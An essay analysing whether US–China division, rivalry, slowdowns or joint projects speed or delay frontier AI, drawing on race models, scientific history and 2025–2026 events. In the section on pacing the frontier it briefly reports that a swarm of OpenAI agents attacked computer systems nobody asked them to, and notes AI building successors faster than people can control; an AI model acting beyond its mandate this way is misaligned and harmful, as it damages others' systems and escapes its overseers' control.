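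Han, Jiang and Mei measured the division another way, by counting how often Chinese and American patents cite each other. Aghion and colleagues report that, by this measure, China's dependence on American technology rose and then fell over the past two decades. Export controls alone can't explain the fall, since the broad controls on chips began only in 2022. Chinese inventors would also have needed American patents less as their own technology improved.

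### When separated communities join

Even if dividing scientists reduces their output, joining them has had mixed effects, partly because newcomers compete with the people already there.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States, bringing methods that were little known in the West. Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians who worked in the newcomers' specialities with those who didn't. Those who shared the newcomers' specialities became less productive, and more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The Soviet mathematicians' own papers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole produced much more.

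Universities had a limited number of posts, and journals had limited space. Suppose a field has 100 posts, each held by a mathematician who writes one paper a year. Ten stronger mathematicians arrive, take ten of the posts and write two papers a year each. The original mathematicians now produce 90 papers instead of 100, but the field produces 110. The original mathematicians can therefore lose while the field advances, though the field gains only half as much as it would if the ten newcomers had been added to the original 100.

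The newcomers' knowledge can also change how others work. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) found that mathematicians began working in larger teams after the Soviet collapse, especially in fields where Soviet research had been strong. They argued that the newly available Soviet work had advanced the frontier of knowledge, so mathematicians had more to learn and responded by specialising and combining their skills.

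Where the number of places can grow, newcomers may add much more. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) studied chemists who fled to the United States from Nazi Germany, most of them Jewish. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the refugees' fields relative to the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those fields, while those who already worked there didn't become more productive.

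Access to a rival's inventions can have a similar effect, even if no researchers move. After the First World War, the US government let American firms use German-owned patents. Iaria and colleagues cite Moser and Voena (2012), who found that this increased patenting by American inventors in the 1930s. The benefit therefore took more than a decade to appear, probably because the firms first had to learn how to use the inventions.

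AI research resembles both mathematics and chemistry in some ways. Leading companies can create new jobs whenever they find someone good enough, so a Chinese researcher doesn't have to take an American's post. But compute for experiments is limited in the short run, much as university posts were, so a newcomer's experiments may replace a colleague's. Pooling researchers would then help most if the newcomers had better ideas or, like the refugee chemists, drew others into a promising line of research.

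### Collaboration in published AI research

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year and each pair of countries, they counted the papers that researchers from both countries wrote together and the citations between the two countries' papers.

Raw counts of joint papers can mislead because large countries collaborate more with everyone. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but France accounted for 5% of Italy's international collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's.

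Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each real count with what chance would produce. For every year they generated 500 random networks that, on average, kept each country's total volume of collaboration or citation and its number of partners, but otherwise shuffled who worked with whom. They then calculated a score for each pair:

**z = (actual links − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks**

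A score above 2 means two countries collaborate far more than their size would predict, and a negative score means they collaborate less. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had scores above 2 with 46 countries and China had scores above 2 with 17, but the score between the United States and China was below 2.

Since 2008 the United States and China have written more AI papers together, and cited each other more often, than any other two countries. Both numbers kept rising, but by less than would be expected if each country's growing total of collaborations and citations were distributed at random among countries. This shortfall has widened since 2000.

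The study also traces how other countries' ties with the two have changed since 2000.

| Change in ties since 2000 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

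Some of these positions depend on the method. When Gallo and colleagues adjusted the random networks for variation in countries' totals, Australia moved closer to both powers and Russia moved away from the United States.

Gallo and colleagues describe the overall pattern as polarisation and liken it to the Cold War, but their results could also have a less political explanation. As a country's research grows, its scientists may find more of the partners they need at home or in smaller neighbouring countries. The gap between the United States and China began to widen in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative. The leading European producers of AI research have also drifted apart from one another, with no export controls or espionage campaign between them.

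The data end in 2021, before the export controls and most of the rise of large language models. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, reports that collaboration between the two countries across a wider group of critical technologies peaked in 2019. Even so, the United States remained China's largest research partner.

Countries with close ties to both sides could pass some knowledge between them if direct contact became harder. Neutral countries did this during the First World War, when their scientists went on citing foreign research as before. Today an American laboratory can read a Chinese paper online without a French or Japanese intermediary, so these countries would matter more for unpublished knowledge, such as what a visiting researcher has learned from failed experiments.

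### How far the results carry over to frontier AI

Most of these studies count papers, citations or patents, and none measures how much later a breakthrough arrived. The earlier formulas can be used to convert these losses into a rough estimate of delay. In the sample used by Jia and colleagues, scientists with Chinese co-authors received about 60% of all citations before 2019, so a 10% loss of citations among them is a loss of about 6% for the whole sample. If AI research in the United States lost the same share of its research force, the frontier would arrive about four days later. This estimate assumes that citations measure research effort, and the delay would be shorter if other scientists gained what these scientists lost.

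The delays to wartime journals can be used to estimate the effect of a much harsher division. Suppose a tenth of the leader's progress in methods comes from Chinese ideas, and those ideas arrive 500 days late, as the German chemistry journal did at Harvard in 1917. The formula for complete separation implies that the frontier would be about 20 days behind.

The history suggests that the formula's estimate could be too low, because it counts only the foreign ideas that arrive late. American biochemists also seem to have produced fewer ideas of their own when they lost access to German work. If American AI researchers depend on foreign results in the same way, losing Chinese papers would also slow their own work.

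How much American laboratories would lose depends on how much they rely on China. In the wartime study's model, the loss grows in proportion to a field's use of top research from the other camp. American biologists, who took 6% of their top references from the other side, would therefore lose about a fifth as much as the biochemists, who took 32%. If American innovations in AI far outnumber Chinese ones, as ChinaTalk believes, American laboratories are probably closer to the biologists and Chinese laboratories to the biochemists.

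Secrecy further weakens the comparison with academic science. University scientists published their best work, so a closed border cut others off from it. American AI companies already keep their best methods from one another, so they bear much of that loss even without a closed border. The comparison is also weaker because the China Initiative and the NIH investigations affected scientists who depended on federal grants and university posts, while the leading AI companies pay for their own research.

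The effects on universities could still reach those companies after some years, because the companies recruit from doctoral programmes and use published research, and both draw on the scientists and students whom the restrictions affected. An earlier draft of the Aghion study, *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?* (2023), found that affected Chinese researchers moved towards more basic research. If these researchers publish work they would not otherwise have done, American laboratories might eventually gain from it.

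Equipment is probably the largest difference between these earlier cases and frontier AI. In the early 20th century, people mattered more to science than buildings and machines, according to Waldinger (2016), cited by Iaria and colleagues. A biochemist in 1920 who received the latest German journal could usually try its methods in an ordinary laboratory. An AI researcher often needs a large supply of chips to try a new method, so these studies provide little evidence about the effect of export controls.

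## Rivalry: whether competition adds more effort than division wastes

The estimates so far assume that American and Chinese companies would put the same money and work into AI whether or not they were rivals. If fear of losing makes them spend more, a divided world could reach a given capability sooner than a united one, even though it wastes part of what it spends.

### What race models predict

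Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled several firms seeking the same invention. The first to find it wins a prize, and the others get nothing. Each firm pays for all its research at the start, and a firm that pays more is likely to succeed sooner. Adding competitors makes each firm spend less, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Discovery still comes sooner on average, because more firms are trying.

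*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research year by year and stop as soon as any of them wins.

**expected profit = (V × h − x) / (a + h + r) − F**

In this version of the model, each firm pays a cost to enter the race, then spends money every year until one firm succeeds and wins the prize. A firm's yearly spending determines the rate at which it is likely to succeed. When rivals speed up, the race is likely to end sooner, so the firm expects to pay its yearly costs for less time. Hurrying therefore costs it less overall, and each firm spends more per year as competitors join.

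Frontier AI companies have both upfront and ongoing costs. A company that builds a data centre commits the money in advance, as in Loury's model, but it can cut spending on rented chips and salaries if a rival wins.

Loury's result about lower spending applies to races that already have at least two competitors. Going from one project to two can raise spending even in his model, because a lone project has no rival to beat. At 10% annual interest, his formula implies that each of two rivals would spend more than a lone project would if the lone project were expected to finish within about six years.

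*The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, gives conditions under which rivalry adds no research effort. In their model, a firm can run several research projects at once, and if two firms succeed, a price war leaves neither with a profit. An extra project adds profit only if all the others fail, whoever owns them, so a merged firm would have the same reason to run each project as separate firms would.

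The economist Jennifer Reinganum pointed out that in models like Loury's, firms choose their spending only once. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) instead lets competitors see each other's progress and respond. In its model, both sides try hardest when the race is close, and the leader tries harder than the follower. Effort falls as the gap widens because the follower is less likely to catch up and the leader faces less risk of being overtaken. By this reasoning, export controls that widen the gap would reduce effort on both sides.

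*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared competition with patenting among 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The paper's explanation is that competition gives firms with similar technology a strong reason to get ahead, but reduces what a firm that is behind would earn by catching up.

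In one model, a follower can copy the leader's previous technology whenever the leader takes another step. The leader can never get more than one step ahead, so once it has that lead, it stops trying to advance. If AI worked this way, Chinese copying would slow the frontier by discouraging American research. But the leading American company also has American rivals close behind it, which gives it a reason to keep innovating.

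### A race with numbers

Suppose one merged project spends 100 units a year and takes 12 months on average to reach some level of capability. Two rivals could do the same work, but a quarter of their combined effort would repeat what the other had done. Using Loury's formula, with each side's rate of success proportional to its spending:

**average wait = 12 months × 100 / (0.75 × combined spending)**

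| Yearly spending | Average wait | First rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged project, 100 | 12 months | no race |
| Rivals, 50 and 50 | 16 months | 50% |
| Rivals, 67 and 67 | 12 months | 50% |
| Rivals, 80 and 80 | 10 months | 50% |
| Rivals, 100 and 50 | 10.7 months | 67% |

If division leaves total spending unchanged, it delays frontier AI by four months. Rivalry makes up for this delay once it raises combined spending by a third. If results grew only with the square root of spending, combined spending would have to rise by 78%.

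For the United States and China, the leader's spending matters most. The earlier estimates imply that adding all of China's researchers and chips to a united American project would advance the frontier by about two and a quarter months, if that project otherwise received no Chinese ideas. To make up for losing that gain, rivalry would have to increase the leader's compute by about two-thirds. The actual delay from division is shorter because American laboratories already read Chinese papers. If the delay were one month, a quarter more compute would be enough.

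### Space spending before and after the moon landing

The Soviet Union put the first person into orbit in April 1961. Six weeks later, President Kennedy asked Congress to fund a landing on the Moon. US budget records list NASA's spending by fiscal year, which then ended in June.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.8% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
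| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% |

Rivalry explains the rise in spending well, since Kennedy wanted a goal that the United States could reach before the Soviet Union. The fall is harder to explain, because it began three years before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. After inflation, spending had dropped by about a third by June 1969 and by about two-thirds by 1975, with more than half of the cut coming before the landing.

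The Gemini missions of 1965 and 1966 had put the United States ahead in crewed spaceflight, so the early decline fits Harris and Vickers's prediction that effort drops as the gap widens. But NASA had also built most of the rockets and launch sites it needed, and the Vietnam War was taking more of the federal budget. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

NASA depended on one government's wish to win. AI companies have paying customers and would still compete for them if China dropped out.

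### What changed after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia's investors sold because a cheap, strong model suggested that companies might need fewer chips, so they evidently did not expect a spending race.

American companies did not cut their spending after DeepSeek released R1, but the release doesn't seem to have made them plan faster growth either. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending by more than 50%, from about $150 billion in 2023 to $230 billion in 2024. Their plans for 2025, most of which they announced in the weeks after R1, came to as much as $320 billion, about 40% more. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, the day after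 R1's release, too soon for it to have been a response.

OpenAI reports that its computing capacity, measured by the power it uses, also grew about as fast in 2025 as in 2024, roughly tripling each year. Companies order chips and buildings many months ahead, though, so much of the 2025 growth must reflect earlier decisions.

The effect on release dates was faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that the company would bring some releases forward. Releasing models earlier doesn't mean that OpenAI built them sooner.

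Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued at the time that R1 followed existing trends of falling costs and rising spending. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could already build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them.

The response in China was more visible. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes new confidence among the country's leaders, who invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. Alibaba competes with DeepSeek at home, so domestic rivalry may have motivated its pledge as much as competition with the United States did.

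US politicians increasingly cited competition with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri cites Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI's statement to the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never became law.

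It is hard to say how much of this R1 caused. President Trump had promised during his 2024 campaign to repeal his predecessor's AI order, and he did so on his first day in office, the same day R1 was released. The clearest tightening against China came in April 2025, when the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, but it reversed that decision three months later. Rhodium Group attributes the reversal partly to trade bargaining and Nvidia's lobbying.

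### Rivals abroad and rivals down the road

If competition drives AI spending, most of that competition may be among American firms. Before DeepSeek released R1, the researcher Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours that an average engineer at DeepMind probably didn't wake up thinking about Baidu's or Alibaba's benchmark scores. DeepMind's main rivals were Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang found engineers in Shenzhen anxious to catch up with the United States, so rivalry between the countries may add more effort in China than in America.

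American AI companies also have more to lose commercially to each other than to Chinese rivals. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Another of its articles, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back a model risks losing customers, investors and researchers to competitors. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, which an American company could do as easily as a Chinese one.

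In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the top American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Harris and Vickers are right that close races produce the most effort, competition among the American laboratories should matter more than competition with China.

Future evidence could help to separate the two.

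| What to compare | If China drives American spending | If American rivals drive it |
|---|---|---|
| American budgets after the November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese firms | Growth slows as the Chinese threat recedes | Little change |
| Budgets and release dates after strong new models | Larger response to Chinese models | Larger response to American models |
| Spending in different fields | Rises most where Chinese models are strongest | Rises most where American rivals are strongest |

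The first comparison should use budgets rather than chip counts, because the rule also frees chips for American companies to buy. None of the comparisons would capture rivalry's effect on government. Fear of China might speed up permits for power plants or block safety laws, which would help all American laboratories even if their managers ignored DeepSeek.

### Using a lead to slow down

Whoever holds a secure lead could choose to slow the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could outrun people's ability to control them, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take more time to make them safe, with outside evaluators checking their work.

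He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he also argues that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. A lead of six to 12 months would therefore allow about half the time he wants. The rest would have to come from a larger lead or from China slowing down too, and he proposes both tighter export controls and talks with Beijing.

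Anthropic has since delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help build future models. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. One company's delay need not slow the frontier, and Google released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that a company like his own getting ahead "also accelerates the field".

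President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. China's government dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A Chinese industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it continues.

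Many safety rules would use up very little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules then under discussion would add 1% to 2% to training costs. That would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, a loss of less than three days by the conversion formula used earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and doubts that China would push the frontier far if it caught up. A deliberate one-year slowdown is a much larger step, and whether the United States could keep its lead through one depends on how the slowdown would affect China's progress.

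### Why the follower may slow too

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis questions whether Chinese laboratories would keep their present speed if the leader slowed, since they would have less to copy. It calls their approach "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Drafting includes copying proven methods and buying training data after its price has fallen, as well as distillation.

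The effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from following. Suppose American companies advance at a share u of their normal pace for T months, and a share d of Chinese progress rises and falls with theirs. Then

**months of lead lost = T × (1 − u) × (1 − d)**

If American companies work at half speed for a year, the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been. If Chinese progress is independent (d = 0), the American lead also shrinks by six months. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, the lead shrinks by three months. If all of it does, the lead stays the same and AI progress slows worldwide.

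The value of d is unknown. MTS Live's *America First* proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones, and calls its case for a unilateral slowdown speculative. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture and denied that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

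Chinese laboratories also wouldn't slow as soon as American ones did. They are about half a year behind the American models already available and could keep learning from them. An American slowdown of only a few months might therefore narrow the gap before the lack of newer models to learn from held Chinese laboratories back much.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits what companies can use, such as compute or AI systems that automate research. ChinaTalk thinks American companies would lose part of their lead but probably keep the rest. By the earlier formula, giving up three-quarters of their compute would set them back only about six months, and Chinese laboratories would still be short of chips.

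In the second case, companies keep building at full speed but test their models for longer before release. The frontier doesn't slow, because it includes unreleased models. ChinaTalk puts the gap between public models at seven months and the true gap, which counts unreleased models, at nine. The next table shows what happens if American companies hold each model back for another six months.

| How much Chinese models slip | Gap between public models | True gap |
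|---|---|---|
| No slip | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

If Chinese developers gain nothing from following American releases, delaying those releases would let Chinese models almost catch up with the public American ones, but the true gap, which includes unreleased models, would stay the same. If following does help them, the delay could widen the true gap. ChinaTalk considers a large effect plausible because it estimates that following saves China at least six months. But spies could still steal an unreleased model, and holding models back would reduce the revenue American companies use to buy chips.

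Dependence can also change. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western chips. If they can, Chinese laboratories would be freer to advance alone. A narrower gap might also make them try harder, as Harris and Vickers's model predicts, so the share d measured today could be too high if the United States slowed down.

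### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian doubts that a larger lead would persuade the United States to slow down. Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible so that democracies have room to slow down, but slowing down would shrink the lead. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Earlier policy had no clear threshold either, and Rhodium Group describes the Biden administration's export controls as an attempt to create as wide a lead as possible.

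Qian argues the obstacle is mostly psychological. When China trails on benchmarks, people point to another advantage, such as its talent, electricity or data, or how widely companies use its models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. Qian thinks many people are still reacting to R1 and mistake China's resources and stated ambitions for capabilities. If so, a few more months of lead would do little to ease the fear, because it doesn't come from the size of the gap.

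The arms race of the 1960s supports this view. American politicians had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The United States was ahead, yet it built up to more than 1,000 such missiles by 1967. Its planners wanted enough missiles to survive a first strike, so they had a reason to keep building whether or not they were ahead. Supporters of a larger AI lead have similar reasons, since they expect advanced AI to bring military power and don't know how much will be decisive.

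## Joint projects: whether pooling would speed the frontier

A joint project would end some of the rivalry between its members and give one team all their chips, staff and data. Whether it would build better models sooner depends on who joins, how well they work together, and whether the founders want speed. A government could merge the laboratories in its own country, or friendly countries could form an alliance, but only a project that included both the United States and China would end the division between them.

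### What the proposals are for

Plans for an American project usually aim to beat China, but they differ on how. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case on security, claiming that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Better security would protect the American lead but wouldn't speed up research. "IV. The Project", a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted that Washington would start asking for an AI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027.

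In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer an open, civilian programme like Apollo. They think trying to lock up knowledge would fail and hold back American progress. Their programme would pay for alternatives to today's main designs, for energy and data, and for helping ordinary businesses use AI. It would spread money over many approaches instead of concentrating chips on one model.

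The US government's large AI programme also spreads its money across many projects. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and eight months later the Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Officials compare its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, and the government has committed more than $5 billion. But the programme applies AI to fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and leaves the frontier laboratories separate.

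Proposals for an alliance put less weight on speed. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. It would start with a pilot, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield compares it with a private project and a national one on seven criteria: legitimacy, security, safety, feasibility, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and how little it would antagonise other countries. Speed isn't among them. The alliance ranks first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. Belfield's closest model for the alliance is the F-35 fighter programme, which was notorious for delays and overspending.

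Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out an alliance in more detail. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The alliance would be modelled on Intelsat, which built the first worldwide satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States and the other founders would together hold 67%.

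Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ calculations outside the project unless the project approved them. Grok 3, the largest model known in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Berg and Ho. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would pass the limit about seven months after Grok 3. The ban would therefore probably cover models that companies are already training, though the project could raise the limit.

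Forethought wants this monopoly partly so that the project can slow down. It argues that pauses of even a few months could be very valuable once AI systems start improving themselves. But the project would also pay for much larger training runs, so it might speed up the frontier before slowing it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a related proposal to limit AI systems' ability to do AI research, which is the ability most likely to speed up the frontier. Forethought no longer plans to pursue most of this work, and the proposal's author has become less sure that an international project is desirable.

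Few proposals include both rivals. Belfield calls a joint US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has military uses and a partner could steal the models. Forethought would let China join after the founders, as one of several later members that together could buy up to 23% of the equity.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on monitoring nuclear tests but built their weapons separately. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how, in 1988, they tested ways to detect each other's underground explosions, to check compliance with a treaty limiting such explosions. The United States and China could similarly develop ways to check each other's data centres without sharing chips or methods, but this wouldn't speed up the frontier.

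### Whether one Western project would be faster

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one Western project with several competing ones. Merging the laboratories' compute should speed up the work. By the earlier conversion formula, merging the five leading American laboratories would bring the frontier forward by about five and a half months. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why the United States might lose this gain:

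- **Bureaucracy.** A central project would probably need more approvals and have more layers of management.
- **Fewer independent attempts.** With fewer projects, there might be less innovation.
- **A Chinese response.** China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

China might also merge its own laboratories in response, which would mainly narrow the gap. A blockade could delay the frontier itself, but it would also harm China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

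Hadshar and Davidson don't put numbers on these effects and find the overall effect on speed unclear. A simple calculation shows how much friction would matter. A merger brings a one-time gain, while a slower pace costs something every month:

**months until the gain is gone = months gained / share of pace lost**

If the merged project works 10% slower than the leading laboratory would have, it loses its five-and-a-half-month gain after about four and a half years. The gain lasts a little over two years if the project is 20% slower, and about 18 months if it is 30% slower.

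A faster American project might also slow down later, because a larger lead would make this safer. But Hadshar and Davidson think a government that had merged the laboratories to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people.

They also don't expect high costs to force every laboratory into one project. Suppose each project must spend 100 units to build AGI, and the technology earns 250 in total. Two projects could split the income and each make a profit of 25.

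Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to pool only part of the work. A central project could do the pre-training and safety testing, then let several companies develop the model further and sell it. This would avoid duplicated pre-training while preserving competition in post-training. Another possibility is to make the leader sell older models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, buyers would get models about ten months behind the frontier. This would help followers but wouldn't directly speed up the leader.

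### When management matters more than resources

A merged project would need to use all its chips as well as the best laboratory uses its own. This depends on thousands of decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to run and when to stop a failing one. Small differences in these decisions can add up, so a badly run project could fall behind a well-run one that has far less money.

Data centre building times can differ greatly. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

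Competition also lets the best-run laboratory set the pace. Suppose five laboratories have equal resources but, because of their management, work at speeds of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The frontier advances at 120. If they merge and the new project has average management, it works at 100 for the same resources, or 17% slower. The five and a half months gained by merging would then be lost in less than three years. If the fastest laboratory's managers took over, the project might keep the gain, but a government might not know which managers to choose, and people who run a company well may not be able to run something five times as large.

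Laboratories can also share chips without merging. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company that can't make the best use of its chips can earn money by renting them to a rival that can. The more often this happens, the less a merger would speed up frontier AI.

Companies could also concentrate more of their own chips on frontier AI, but choose not to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly three times as many as its laboratory DeepMind used at the end of 2025. Giving them all to DeepMind would move it ahead by about five months, according to the conversion formula. But Google would lose its cloud customers and have no AI chips left to run its other products. A national project that took those chips would cause the same losses.

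Smaller joint projects show some of the bureaucracy involved. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) covers 14 projects that built open language models. At AI Singapore, most outside contributions required a contract, and a project member said that agreeing on the scope of a partnership involved "some bureaucracy". In Germany, ten organisations divided the OpenGPT-X project into separate packages for infrastructure, data, training and evaluation.

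OpenGPT-X, a project with ten partners, started in 2022 and released its seven-billion-parameter model, Teuken, in November 2024. The French company Mistral released a model of the same size about five months after its founding in 2023. But Mistral had more money, as well as experienced researchers from Meta and DeepMind, and OpenGPT-X also had to cover all 24 official EU languages. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in speed came from having ten partners.

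### The record of large joint projects

| Project | Members | Original target | Result or current target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | United States, joined by Britain and Canada | As soon as possible | First test in July 1945 | About $2 billion |
| Human Genome Project | Laboratories in six countries, including the United States and China | 2005 | April 2003 | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars |
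| ITER fusion reactor | EU, United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea | 2016 | 2034 | Rose from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion |
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | CERN's European members, with help from others | 2005 | First collisions in 2009 | More than 4 billion Swiss francs |

In July 1941 a British government committee concluded that a uranium bomb was possible, and its report helped persuade American leaders to start a full-scale programme. President Roosevelt suggested working together that autumn, but British leaders hesitated, and within a year the Americans had overtaken them. Britain merged its programme into the American Manhattan Project only in August 1943. About two dozen British scientists went to the Los Alamos laboratory, where more than 2,000 people worked by 1945.

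General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later called the British contribution helpful but not vital. He also thought that without Britain's continuing interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. The British report may have sped up the project more than the later merger did, which suggests that an idea can help the leading country more than extra staff.

Congress ended most nuclear cooperation in August 1946, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, seven years after the United States. The cut-off clearly hurt Britain, but a shortage of money after the war also contributed to the delay. It is unknown whether the United States lost any time. Pooling had also helped a rival, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, gave the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949.

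The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, later named Celera, that would read the human genome within three years. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, doubled its funding for the public project within days, and that autumn the project's leaders moved their target completion date from 2005 to 2003. Both teams announced drafts in June 2000.

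The timing suggests that competition from a rival sped up the joint project, but both teams also had new machines that read DNA faster. The teams weren't fully separate, either, because the joint project put its data online every day and Celera used it without publishing its own in the same way. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the genes they covered by 20% to 30%.

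Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed a joint fusion reactor, which became ITER, in 1985. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and came back in 2003, and the members then argued for 18 months over whether to build in France or Japan. They signed the agreement in 2006. Each member makes some of the parts so that its own industry learns how, and engineers in France have to fit them together. Some parts didn't fit or had cracks, and repairs contributed to the project's delay.

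The United States and China are both members of the ITER fusion project, which shows that they can share a large scientific project, but also how slow one can be when members divide the manufacturing for political reasons. Nobody has built a reactor of this kind alone, so we can't tell how much faster one country would have been. An AI project wouldn't have to repeat ITER's manufacturing problems, because AI chips are finished products that companies can install in months.

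**CERN.** Twelve European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954, and in November 1959 it switched on the world's most powerful particle accelerator. The Brookhaven laboratory in New York started a slightly stronger one eight months later, so a project involving 12 governments could keep up with one involving a single government. Brookhaven's physicists had helped by sharing the key design idea with their European colleagues in 1952. Brookhaven then made better use of its machine, and its physicists discovered a second type of neutrino in 1962, after CERN had given up a similar experiment.

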